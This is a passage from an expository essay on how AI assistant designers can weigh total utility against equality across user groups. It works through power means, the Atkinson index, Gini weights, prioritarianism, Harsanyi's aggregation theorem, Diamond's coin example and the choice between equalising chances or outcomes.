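Maximin belongs to the family only as a limit, and it fails the first condition. It rates the personalised assistant that gave the three groups 9, 9 and 5.5 no higher than policy 3, although A and B gain a great deal and C loses nothing. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the second-worst-off whenever the worst-off are level, then the third, and so on. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) describes both leximin and maximin as the limit of the family, without distinguishing between them.

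### The price of inequality

If everybody has the same utility, the power mean equals that utility whatever p is. The score of an unequal option is therefore its *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility that would be as good as the actual spread if everyone had it. Policy 1 has an average utility of 6.33, but a designer who ranks by Nash welfare regards it as just as good as giving everybody 4.33. The loss from inequality is 2 units per person, or 32% of the average. When p is −1, the loss is 61%. Under policy 2, it is less than 1% in both cases.

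This percentage is the *Atkinson index*. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains how the economist Tony Atkinson introduced it in 1970 to make the value judgments behind inequality statistics explicit:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / average)

*Tax Salience* (2026) proves that the ratio in brackets is the only measure of equality that meets two conditions. It equals 1 when everyone has the same amount, and multiplying it by the average ranks options in the same order as the welfare function. A designer can therefore report the average and the degree of equality separately without changing the rule.

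Atkinson expressed inequality aversion as ε = 1 − p, so the sum has an ε of 0 and Nash welfare an ε of 1. Computer scientists use both conventions, and Park and colleagues write Atkinson's ε as γ. An auditor who reads that a developer set "the fairness parameter" to zero needs to find out whether that parameter is p, which would mean Nash welfare, or ε, which would mean no inequality aversion.

To explain the parameter intuitively, Atkinson imagined carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If the richer person has twice as much, at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the money has to arrive. Creedy calculates that 13% can leak out when ε is 0.2, and half when ε is 1. By the same formula, three quarters can leak out when ε is 2. The same reasoning applies to small changes in utility, so when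 ε is 1, a small gain to somebody with half as much utility counts double.

### Using the switch points

To choose among the three policies, a designer only needs to know whether p is above 0.6, between 0.6 and −6.6, or below −6.6, and the leaky bucket helps with that. At p = 0.6, a small gain to somebody with half as much utility counts about 1.3 times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. Anybody who would give it more weight than that should reject policy 1. At p = −6.6, it counts about 190 times as much, so choosing policy 3 over policy 2 on these grounds requires an extreme view, even though the two policies look similar.

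In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit posed a question that can serve the same purpose. If everyone is at 150 in one world, and half the people are at 200 and the other half at some lower number N in another, at what N are the two worlds equally good? A utilitarian would say 100, somebody who uses Nash welfare would say 112.5, and somebody who uses a p of −1 would say 120. In the running example, an answer below about 106 implies policy 1, one between 106 and 137 implies policy 2, and a higher one implies policy 3. Parfit expected people who value both equality and total benefit to find the range from 120 to 150 hard to judge. That range corresponds to every p from −1 down to maximin, so a designer should expect people's answers to be vague at the more egalitarian end.

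In real systems, the options aren't known in advance, and training a policy for each value of p takes a lot of computation. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) observe in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p sometimes lead to very different policies. Their method builds a short list of policies, starting with the best one for a very low p. It then searches upwards for a p at which that policy still achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score, trains another policy there, and repeats until it reaches the p that corresponds to total utility. The number of policies depends on the chosen fraction and on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, but not on the number of people.

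A test of the method used data from an Indian maternal health programme in which health workers can telephone only a limited number of mothers each week. Two policies were enough to achieve at least 98% of the best score across the whole range of p, compared with 55% for two policies picked at random. Staff could then compare the two policies' effects on different age and education groups and choose between them directly.

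In the running example, policy 2 achieves at least 89% of the best score for every p, whereas policy 1 falls to 18% under maximin. That is a good reason to choose policy 2 if the people responsible can't agree on p. However, the switch points depend on which policies are available. Without policy 2, the best choice would switch directly from policy 1 to policy 3 at a p of about 0.5.

### Weighting people by rank

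The *generalised Gini rule* lines people up from worst-off to best-off and gives each position a fixed weight, with the largest weight at the bottom:

welfare = w₁ × (lowest utility) + w₂ × (second lowest) + … + wₙ × (highest)

Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the rule with positive weights that decrease from the worst-off to the best-off, because the total then rises whenever anyone gains, people are treated alike, and a more equal spread scores higher. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to steer already trained systems. *LEMUR* (2026) uses it only to evaluate how well a learned policy serves two teachers with different preferences.

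With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, policy 1 scores 5.4, policy 2 scores 5.55 and policy 3 scores 5.5. Because A and B have the same utility under each policy, only the weight on the worst-off group affects the ranking. Policy 1 ranks first when that weight is below about 0.43, policy 2 when it is between 0.43 and 0.5, and policy 3 when it is above 0.5.

The Gini rule's weights depend only on rank. With these weights, a unit of utility for the lowest person counts 2.25 times as much as a unit for the highest, whether they are at 1 and 9 or at 8.9 and 9. Under Nash welfare, which is a power mean, the ratio depends on how far behind the lowest person is, so it would be 9 in the first case and about 1.01 in the second.

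The two also differ in how they treat people whom the decision doesn't affect. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) gives an example in which four people could have utilities of 5, 5, 5 and 5, or of 10, 3, 5 and 5. With Gini weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, the first option scores 50 and the second 47. If the last two people instead have utilities of 80 and 30 in both options, the first scores 175 and the second 182. The ranking reverses, although the choice still affects only the first two people.

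The reversal happens because the person who can gain 5 has a weight of 1 in the original case, where they would be the best-off of the four, but a weight of 3 in the other case, where two people are ahead of them. No power mean can reverse in this way. A developer using the Gini rule could change which policy it selects by adding an unaffected group to the evaluation. Some egalitarians would accept that, since a person's rank in a society does depend on everyone else.

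### The moral arguments

The case for maximizing total utility starts from what a unit means. Parfit stipulates that every unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient. Rising from 99 to 100 is then as large a gain as rising from 9 to 10, and a utilitarian sees no reason to prefer either gain. Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 takes 6 units from A and B to give 4 to C, and A and B could fairly ask why C's units should count for more than theirs. Harsanyi's theorem provides a separate argument based on choices under risk, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it in support of adding up users' utilities in RLHF.

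Maximising the sum of utilities often helps the worst-off, because the same amount of money or assistance usually does more for people who have little. If the utilities already reflect this, a designer who lowers p to allow for it counts the effect twice. But the sum can still favour the better-off. In a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a parent can move to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where a second child could get treatment for a serious condition. Parfit puts the children's well-being at 25 and 9 in the suburb and at 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the larger sum, but Nagel finds it more urgent to help the second child. Nash welfare also favours the suburb, by 225 to 200. Favouring the city takes more inequality aversion than Nash welfare provides, with p below about −0.9.

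*Prioritarianism* explains that judgment by holding that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It ranks options by adding up transformed utilities, g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g rises with utility but ever more slowly. The Kolm rule and every power mean with a finite p below 1 rank options this way. C's claim to better answers then depends on how badly off C is, not on how C compares with A and B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarian rules are the only impartial rules that count every gain as an improvement, reward equalising transfers, ignore unaffected people and avoid sudden jumps.

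The obvious objection is that the theory doesn't specify which g to use, and the choice has large consequences. When p is 0, a big enough gain to one person can always make up for another person's loss, but when p is negative, it may not. For example, if p is −1 and one person's utility falls from 1 to 0.5, the utilities of nine people at 9 would have to rise without limit to offset the loss. A designer who picks a negative p should be willing to defend this consequence.

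Telic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, believe that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. He tests this with a divided world, where half the people have a well-being of 100, the other half have 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. He asks whether it would be better if everyone had 140. The reason for answering yes can't be envy or domination, so it must be the inequality itself or priority for those at 100. Most users of an assistant are in a similar position, since they never see the answers that others get. Much of the usual case against inequality is about its effects on relations between people, and that part is weaker here than it is for incomes, except where better answers give some people power over others.

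The best-known difficulty for telic egalitarians is the *levelling-down objection*. Suppose A and B fell from 9 to 1 under policy 1. The inequality would be gone, and a telic egalitarian has to say this is an improvement in one respect, although it benefits nobody. Moderate egalitarians reply that the outcome would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) doesn't think this reply is enough, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view.

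Designers can avoid the worst version of the problem by checking that their rule's score never falls when somebody gains and nobody loses. Power means pass this test for positive utilities, as do Gini rules with positive weights. The rule in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, which subtracts α times the standard deviation from the average, can fail it. For example, if α is 1.5, policy 1 scores about 0.7, while leaving all three groups at 1 scores 1.

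Apart from levelling down, the disagreement between egalitarians and prioritarians matters less in practice than in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by total utility minus some measure of inequality. Under Nash welfare, for instance, policy 1 has a total of 19 and an inequality penalty of about 6. An egalitarian and a prioritarian can therefore agree on the same rule for different reasons.

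The argument for maximin is that the people who do worst have the strongest complaint. Under policy 3, no other policy on the list would serve C better, and A and B, who would do better under another policy, are no worse off than C. Yet maximin would also choose 5.5 for everybody over an option that gave one person 5.4 and a million others 100. Leximin has the same flaw. A designer drawn to maximin because some outcomes are unacceptable may want a threshold instead. *Sufficientism* gives absolute priority to people below a set level and then maximises the total above it. In the running example, it selects policy 2 for any threshold above 1 and up to 5, so the designer would only need to decide roughly what counts as an answer that C can use.

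In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants which of three proposals for improving local health services was the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by $51, $1 and $1 for the three groups, by $1, $101 and $101, or by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, and the third has the largest product. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people chose the largest total over the best outcome for the worst-off. Both findings suggest that most people's views lie between the extremes, but asking for a "compromise" may encourage people to look for balance. The two rules usually agree, and when the researchers generated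 outcomes at random, the sum and the product picked different proposals only about 17% of the time.

### Faults that appear in practice

Nash welfare can't distinguish between outcomes where somebody's utility is zero, because the product of utilities is zero no matter what anybody else gets. Negative utilities are worse, because two people at −3 have the same product as two people at 3. Power means with a negative p have similar problems. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes that power means with p below 1 always reward a more equal spread except around zero.

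Adding a constant to everyone's utility to make all the numbers positive weakens the rule. If everyone in the running example gets 10 more, the products become 3,971, 3,840 and about 3,724, and Nash welfare favours policy 1. Cousins shows that as the constant grows, the result for any finite p approaches that of the plain average. Zero utility therefore needs a definite meaning, such as how well a person would do without the assistant. Where no such point exists, the Kolm and generalised Gini rules are safer, since adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking under either rule.

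Even if every utility is positive, values close to zero are hard to estimate accurately enough for a geometric mean. Suppose, to fill in a two-group example from Cousins, that everyone in the first group gets a utility of 1, while in the second group 1% of people get 1 and the rest get 0. The geometric mean of the two group averages is 0.1. A developer who samples 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of finding only zeros and estimating the geometric mean as 0. The same sample would put the ordinary average at 0.5, close to the true value of 0.505.

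Maximin is sensitive to noise for a different reason. It judges a policy by the lowest estimated utility, which is often the estimate with the most negative error. Suppose a policy gives 20 groups a utility of 5 each, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 3.1 on average. With three groups it would be about 4.2, so a policy can look worse just because the developer tested it on more groups. Averaging over the worst-off tenth of users, which is a generalised Gini rule with no weight on the rest, makes the result depend less on any single estimate.

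Cousins found a related problem when training a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The training minimised a power mean of the errors for five racial groups, giving more and more weight to the groups with the most errors. Predictions first improved mainly for Black people, who made up 9.6% of the data, and later for Native Americans, who made up just under 1%. Predictions for the worst-served groups generally improved on new data too, but by less than in training, particularly for small groups.

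Results also depend on whether the rule counts individuals or groups. Suppose that C makes up only 1% of users and that A and B share the rest equally. If each group counts the same, the switch from policy 1 to policy 2 still comes at a p of about 0.6. If each person counts the same, it comes at about −2.3, so Nash welfare now favours policy 1. Maximin gives the same answer either way because the minimum ignores weights, as *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, a study by Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues of how to infer p from past decisions, points out. Some formulas make group size count by multiplying each group's utility by its size before taking the minimum, but that makes a small group look worse off than a large one whose members get the same utility.

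Group averages can also hide inequality. If half of C's members got 9 under policy 2 and half got 1, their average would still be 5 and the product of the group averages would still be 180. Calculating Nash welfare person by person would replace C's average with the geometric mean of 9 and 1, which is 3. The product would fall to 108, and policy 3, at about 166, would rank first.

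## Why risk favours adding utilities, and what egalitarians reply

One argument for adding utilities applies when a policy's results are uncertain, and it doesn't start from any view about equality. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, John Harsanyi (1955) considered a planner, meaning anyone who ranks options on behalf of a group. He proved that if the planner handles risk in the standard way and never overrules a unanimous preference, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Nash welfare and maximin are not sums of this kind, so an egalitarian has to reject one of the assumptions or reinterpret the result.

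### What the theorem assumes

The standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It places four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both X and Y doesn't change which is better.
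- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility. These utilities, which choices between gambles determine, are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. If we set the utility of a person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, an outcome has utility p when they consider it just as good as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If the numbers in the running example are VNM utilities, a member of C considers policy 2 just as good as a gamble with an 89% chance of policy 3 and an 11% chance of policy 1. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant, describes the same preferences.

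The other assumption is *ex ante Pareto*. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem as follows. Suppose that each individual's preferences meet the four conditions, that the planner's do too, and that the planner respects ex ante Pareto. Then for any VNM utilities U₁ to Uₙ for the individuals and W for the planner, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery,

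W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Each term is an expected utility, and b has no effect on the ranking. Harsanyi's original version required only that the planner be indifferent whenever everybody else is. The formula still holds under this requirement, but some weights may be zero or negative.

### Why the answer is a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than two coin tosses. Ann and Bob each have a worst outcome worth 0 and a best outcome worth 1. Let V(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ann gets an outcome worth a and Bob gets one worth b, with V(0, 0) set to 0. Now compare two lotteries:

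| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Both get 0 |
| Separately | Ann gets a, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets b |

Ann has a half chance of a in both lotteries, and Bob has a half chance of b. Neither of them prefers one lottery to the other, so by ex ante Pareto the planner must be indifferent too. Because the planner maximises expected utility, this means that

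½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

The next step is to find V(a, 0). By the definition of her utility, Ann considers an outcome worth a to be as good as a chance a of her best outcome. If Bob gets 0 whatever happens, he doesn't mind which of these Ann receives. The planner must again be indifferent, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). Putting these together,

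V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

which is a weighted sum. The argument extends to any number of people.

An egalitarian is most likely to object to the comparison between the two lotteries. If a and b are equal, Ann and Bob always end up equally well off in the first lottery and never do in the second. Someone who cares about the spread of results will prefer the first, but neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. Under ex ante Pareto, the planner can't have a preference that nobody in the group shares.

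This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, proves the result for any finite list of outcomes without that assumption. If the planner's utility were not a combination of the individuals' utilities and a constant, a small shift of probability between outcomes could change the planner's expected utility and nobody else's. This would contradict ex ante Pareto, which requires the planner to be indifferent when everyone else is.

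The earlier lottery over three versions of policy 1 shows how an egalitarian rule can violate ex ante Pareto. All three groups would have preferred the lottery to policy 3, but a planner who applies Nash welfare to the final results chooses policy 3 because each version of policy 1 has a product of only 81.

### The weights and the missing comparisons

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it is compatible with ranking any of the three policies in the running example first. Giving C more weight has the same effect on the sum as multiplying C's utilities, and the choice of weight determines which policy comes first.

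The theorem rules out weights that depend on how well off a person is. Under Nash welfare, a small gain to C counts nine times as much as the same gain to A under policy 1, but only 1.2 times as much under policy 2. A planner who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must give C the same weight in both cases. The planner can still give a particular group extra weight, but can't shift that weight to whichever group is worst off.

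Equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on one scale, which the theorem does not provide. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Together with the theorem, this implies a plain sum in which everyone has the same utility function. But the principle requires comparing levels of well-being between people. It also implies that everyone ought to have the same attitude to risks to their own well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find incredible.

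Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility would then rank options by average utility. Mongin and Pivato describe two difficulties: observers with different attitudes to risk could still arrive at different rankings, and it is unclear who is choosing once the observer has set aside all of their own preferences.

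The theorem also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. Suppose A thinks an event is 60% likely, B thinks it is 40% likely, and they can bet on it, with the winner gaining 10 units of utility and the loser losing 12. Each expects to gain 1.2, so ex ante Pareto favours the bet, although the total will fall by 2 whatever happens. Mongin and Pivato call this "spurious unanimity". They also present a proof that if two people have different utilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way, a planner can satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions only if the two people assign the same probabilities to everything. An assistant's users disagree about facts as well as values, for instance about whether a treatment works, so a designer has some reason not to follow every unanimous preference.

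### Diamond's coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the planner should maximise expected utility. Suppose one donor heart could go to either of two patients, A and B, and each would have a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The planner can give the heart to A or toss a coin for it. Expected total utility is 1 either way, so the utilitarian sum ranks the options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B "a fair shake".

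His preference conflicts with independence, which implies that if giving the heart to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, any lottery between the two is equally good. It doesn't conflict with ex ante Pareto, since A would rather have the heart for certain and B would rather toss a coin.

A utilitarian can reply that tossing the coin to break a tie is harmless. That works only for exact ties. If A would gain 1.01 instead of 1, the sum is higher when A gets the heart outright and B gets no chance, so anyone who would still toss the coin rejects maximising the sum.

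Harsanyi answered that planners should meet the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Mongin and Pivato report that the economist Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, because the example is meant to test whether expected utility is the right standard. Harsanyi also argued that A and B had already been through a "great lottery of life", in which either could have been in the other's place, so B had already had a chance and a further toss would add nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues responded that a chance of having been somebody else is different from a chance of getting the heart, and that a planner need not treat the two alike.

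Another objection is that Diamond's planner would never stop tossing the coin. Suppose it lands in A's favour. The planner can now give A the heart or toss again, which looks like the original choice. If tossing was strictly better then, it should be strictly better now, and again after the next toss. Theorists often test preferences by working out what they imply for a series of choices, but Bradley and Stefansson observe that theorists have discussed fairness preferences like Diamond's less often than aversion to risk.

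The natural defence is that the two situations differ, because after the first toss B has had a fair chance and lost. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. He considered her preference rational. After the draw, she can tell the losing child that it had its chance.

There are two ways to spell out this defence, and both have problems. One is to count "A has the heart after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "A has the heart without a toss". If A and B care about the difference, it belongs in their utilities, and the sum will then favour tossing. If they don't care, the planner is ranking one outcome above another that is just as good for everybody, which violates ex ante Pareto. The other way is to judge the whole plan in advance and then stick to it, which means giving up independence.

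Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal worked out in 1992 what a planner of the second kind could maximise. Their planner respects ex ante Pareto but strictly prefers a lottery between two equally good options whenever some people favour one and some the other. With a further symmetry condition, this leads to a welfare function that is quadratic in people's expected utilities. For two people, it has the form

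αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_A U_B

The simplest example keeps only the last term, which is Nash welfare applied to expected utilities. If A gets the heart with probability q, the product is q(1 − q), which is highest for an even toss. The product would still be highest for an even toss if A stood to gain ten times as much as B, because that multiplies every product by ten. The toss would then give up 45% of the total that the planner could have achieved, a large loss in exchange for equal chances.

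Diamond's example is also a problem for many egalitarians. However the coin lands, one patient gets the heart and the other doesn't, just as if the planner had given it to one of them without a toss. A rule that assesses only final results, even Nash welfare or maximin, will therefore rank the toss and the direct gift equally. A planner who prefers the toss must care about how people's chances compare. Preferring that Ann and Bob succeed or fail together instead reflects a concern for how their results compare.

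### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection. They argued that even if all of Harsanyi's assumptions are true, his conclusion is not utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, while the theorem adds up VNM utilities, which represent choices between gambles. Someone who prefers a half chance of $1,000 to a certain $500 has VNM utilities in which the second $500 adds more than the first. This reflects only their willingness to gamble and doesn't show that the second $500 does them more good.

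The difference can change the decision. Suppose the figures in the running example measure well-being, and everybody's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them risk-averse. The sums of VNM utility are then 7 for policy 1, 7.14 for policy 2 and 7.04 for policy 3, so a planner who follows the theorem chooses policy 2. A prioritarian who ranked the policies by a power mean of well-being with p = 0.5 would make the same choice.

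Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem, read in this way, ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. It doesn't show that inequality aversion should be zero. If people are right to turn down a fair double-or-nothing bet on their own well-being, the planner should favour the worse-off to a matching degree. This helps a designer who is unsure which p to choose, but it requires a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on gambles.

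Harsanyi's supporters need an extra premise to reach utilitarianism, which John Broome called Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. This implies that taking a fair double-or-nothing bet on all of one's well-being is no worse than declining it, which few people believe at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the hypothesis indirectly, arguing that, given impartiality, everyone ought to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality seems the least arbitrary choice. This defence is not very strong, because a sceptic could equally treat the demand for a single attitude as a reason to doubt the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem.

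Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the dispute is largely verbal. Sen and Weymark assume that "amount of well-being" already had a precise meaning, which VNM utility might fail to match. Greaves tentatively argues that it had no such meaning, because people could say which of two outcomes was better for someone but had no settled way to measure how much better. Similarly, people can agree that one box is bigger than another without having decided whether "twice as big" refers to height or volume. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was free to choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on it.

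Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the critics showed only that VNM utility might not measure well-being, and that several sets of additional assumptions would justify treating it as a measure.

Greaves's reply is less helpful to a developer who has already chosen a measure of utility. If utility means the share of an answer that a person understands, the size of each gain doesn't depend on how people feel about gambles. The theorem then provides no reason to add up those scores, unless people happen to be risk-neutral about how much they understand.

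### Fairer weights, or a different quantity to aggregate

One response accepts the weighted sum and looks for fair weights. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) considers how to divide consumption among people who differ in their attitudes to risk. Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 can give strange results. Suppose that Ann's VNM utility is the square root of her consumption, while Bob is risk-neutral and his utility equals his consumption. If both scales run from 0 at no consumption to 1 at 100 units, and there are 20 units to share, the sum is highest when Ann gets all 20 and Bob gets nothing, simply because he minds risk less.

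Fleurbaey and Zuber instead choose a poverty line, z, and divide each person's utility by its slope at that line:

total = u₁(x₁)/u₁′(z) + … + uₙ(xₙ)/uₙ′(z)

A small increase in consumption then counts equally for everyone exactly at the line. With a line of 4, the best division of the 20 units gives Ann 4 and Bob 16. If there were only 6 units, Ann would get 4 and Bob 2.

They prove that if nobody seeks risk, these are the only weights with which a planner can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and never object to moving consumption from a person above the line to a person below it. The principle is limited to transfers across the line because no planner who satisfies those assumptions can approve of every transfer from richer to poorer when people's attitudes to risk differ. They also derive the same weights from the idea that aversion to risk is a burden, so that a population facing a given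 risk is worse off if its members are more averse to it.

The resulting equality is limited. When there is enough for everyone to reach the line, everyone does, and when there isn't, nobody rises above it. But Bob can still end up with four times as much as Ann. To use the method, a developer would need a resource that can be compared between users, such as how much of an answer they understand, and a level at which the answer becomes usable.

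Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, have the planner aggregate certainty equivalents instead of utilities. A person's *certainty equivalent* for a gamble is the sure amount that they consider just as good. The planner finds each person's certainty equivalent, applies a function v that rises ever more slowly, and averages the results. The certainty equivalents are all in the same unit, such as money, and a planner can find them by asking people to choose between gambles and sure amounts. Under this method, nobody gets a larger share merely because money means more to them.

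Suppose three people face the same gamble, which pays each of them either 16 or 4 with equal probability. One is neutral towards risk, one has a square-root utility and one has a logarithmic utility, so their certainty equivalents are 10, 9 and 8. The alternative gives everyone 8.5 for certain. The average certainty equivalent is 9, so a planner with no inequality aversion accepts the gamble, as two of the three people would. A planner who uses maximin rejects it because the lowest certainty equivalent, 8, is below 8.5.

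The most risk-averse person always has the lowest certainty equivalent for a gamble that everybody faces. As inequality aversion increases without limit, that person comes to decide for the whole group, however large it is. This is odd for a rule meant to protect the worst-off, because all three people receive the same payment, and the one whom maximin protects is more cautious than the others but no poorer.

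The method respects ex ante Pareto, because a gamble that everyone prefers has a higher certainty equivalent for everyone. It avoids Harsanyi's conclusion because the planner no longer maximises expected utility, but this also means the planner may later want to change its plans. Balter and Schweizer show that this problem disappears in their investment model if v is a logarithm.

They also let the planner offer a short menu of gambles instead of a single one. With the best menu, people sort themselves into the groups a fully informed planner would have assigned them to. Similarly, an assistant whose users disagree about how speculative its answers should be could offer a cautious and a bold setting, leaving less for a common rule to decide.

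### The theorem's use in AI alignment

Alignment researchers used Harsanyi's theorem to argue about what a beneficial AI system should maximise. If the system and all the people it serves meet the conditions of expected utility theory, and the system never goes against a unanimous preference, then its goal must be a weighted sum of those people's utilities. A system with any other goal, including one with an extra term for equality, would in some possible choice pick an option that everybody considers worse. Some early proponents added that equality needs no term of its own, because people's aversion to risk already favours spreading resources widely. Hänni lists an AI agent acting for a collection of humans among the theorem's possible applications, but warns that it is unclear how, or whether, the theorem applies to quite a few items on the list.

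The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how often such choices would arise or how much expected utility would be lost. In the running example, the planner who applied Nash welfare to results lowered each group's expected utility by about 0.8 and ensured that no group ended up with a utility of 1. A designer could reasonably accept that trade-off.

Respecting unanimous preferences also doesn't give everybody a reason to cooperate. Suppose two factions want incompatible things from a powerful system, and each would have a 30% chance of getting its way if they fought over it. Unless their weights are exactly equal, a system that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give one faction its way, and the other would have done better by fighting. An even lottery would give each a 50% chance, which both would prefer to a fight.

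Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of the argument's premises. They deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and point out that people often can't compare two options. The proof can't be applied to such a person, because there may be no probability at which Ann is indifferent between her actual outcome and a gamble. They also argue that comparing utilities between people always needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

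A further criticism is that even if the weighted sum is the right ideal, the best procedure for pursuing it need not resemble it. A formula for combining labellers' judgments is only one part of that procedure. For example, a developer might give extra weight to the people a harmful answer would affect most, because they often know more about its effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the aggregation of humanity's preferences with standards that the affected parties negotiate for each kind of AI system. Agreeing on standards is probably easier than agreeing on a common scale of utility. But people negotiating when an assistant should refuse a request must still decide whose losses matter most, and so must still trade total utility against its distribution.

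Technical work on reward models also draws on the theorem. *The Sign Estimator* proposes a way to use pairwise comparisons to learn which responses have the highest average utility, and cites Harsanyi to justify using the average. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities describe sure outcomes, while those in the theorem describe lotteries.

This gap is larger than its place in a footnote suggests. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry model to infer utilities from how consistently people choose one response over another, and these utilities may not match people's attitudes to gambles. Suppose three answers have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for everyone on this consistency scale, but everyone considers the middle answer as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst. If the VNM scale also runs from 0 to 2, the answers' VNM utilities are 0, 1.6 and 2. A developer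 could give everyone the middle answer, or give half the users the best and half the worst. Both options average 1 on the consistency scale, but in VNM utilities the first averages 1.6 and the second averages 1.

The same problem affects the training objective, because an assistant usually samples its responses at random. The objective averages utility over everything the policy might generate, which makes sense only if the utilities describe people's preferences between gambles. To use the theorem properly, a developer could ask users about gambles directly, for instance by having them choose between an assistant that always gives a middling answer and one that gives an excellent answer 80% of the time and a poor one otherwise. Their choices would determine the spacing of each person's utilities, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight each person gets.

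## Deciding whether to equalise chances or outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, a designer who wants more equality has to decide whether to equalise people's chances or their outcomes. The utilitarian sum is the same either way, but any inequality-averse rule gives one score for chances and another for outcomes, and the two scores can favour different policies.

### Four options and two scores

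Suppose there are two equally large groups, A and B, and four options:

- F (fixed): A gets 9 and B gets 1.
- L (lottery): a coin toss decides whether A gets 9 and B gets 1, or the reverse.
- M (moving together): a coin toss decides whether both groups get 9 or both get 1.
- S (safe): both groups get 4.5.

F might be an assistant that always answers in the technical language that A likes. L might be an assistant whose developer picks a style at random. M might be an assistant that relies on a single source, which is either right for everybody or wrong for everybody.

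If W is the welfare function, the two ways of scoring an option are:

ex ante score = W(expected utility of A, expected utility of B)

ex post score = expected value of W(utility of A, utility of B)

With the geometric mean as the welfare function, the scores are as follows.

| | Expected utilities | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| L | 5 and 5 | 5 | 3 |
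| M | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only L's score changes, but that moves L from joint first to joint last. If the designer averages (9, 1) and (1, 9) before applying the rule, the result is (5, 5), which contains no inequality.

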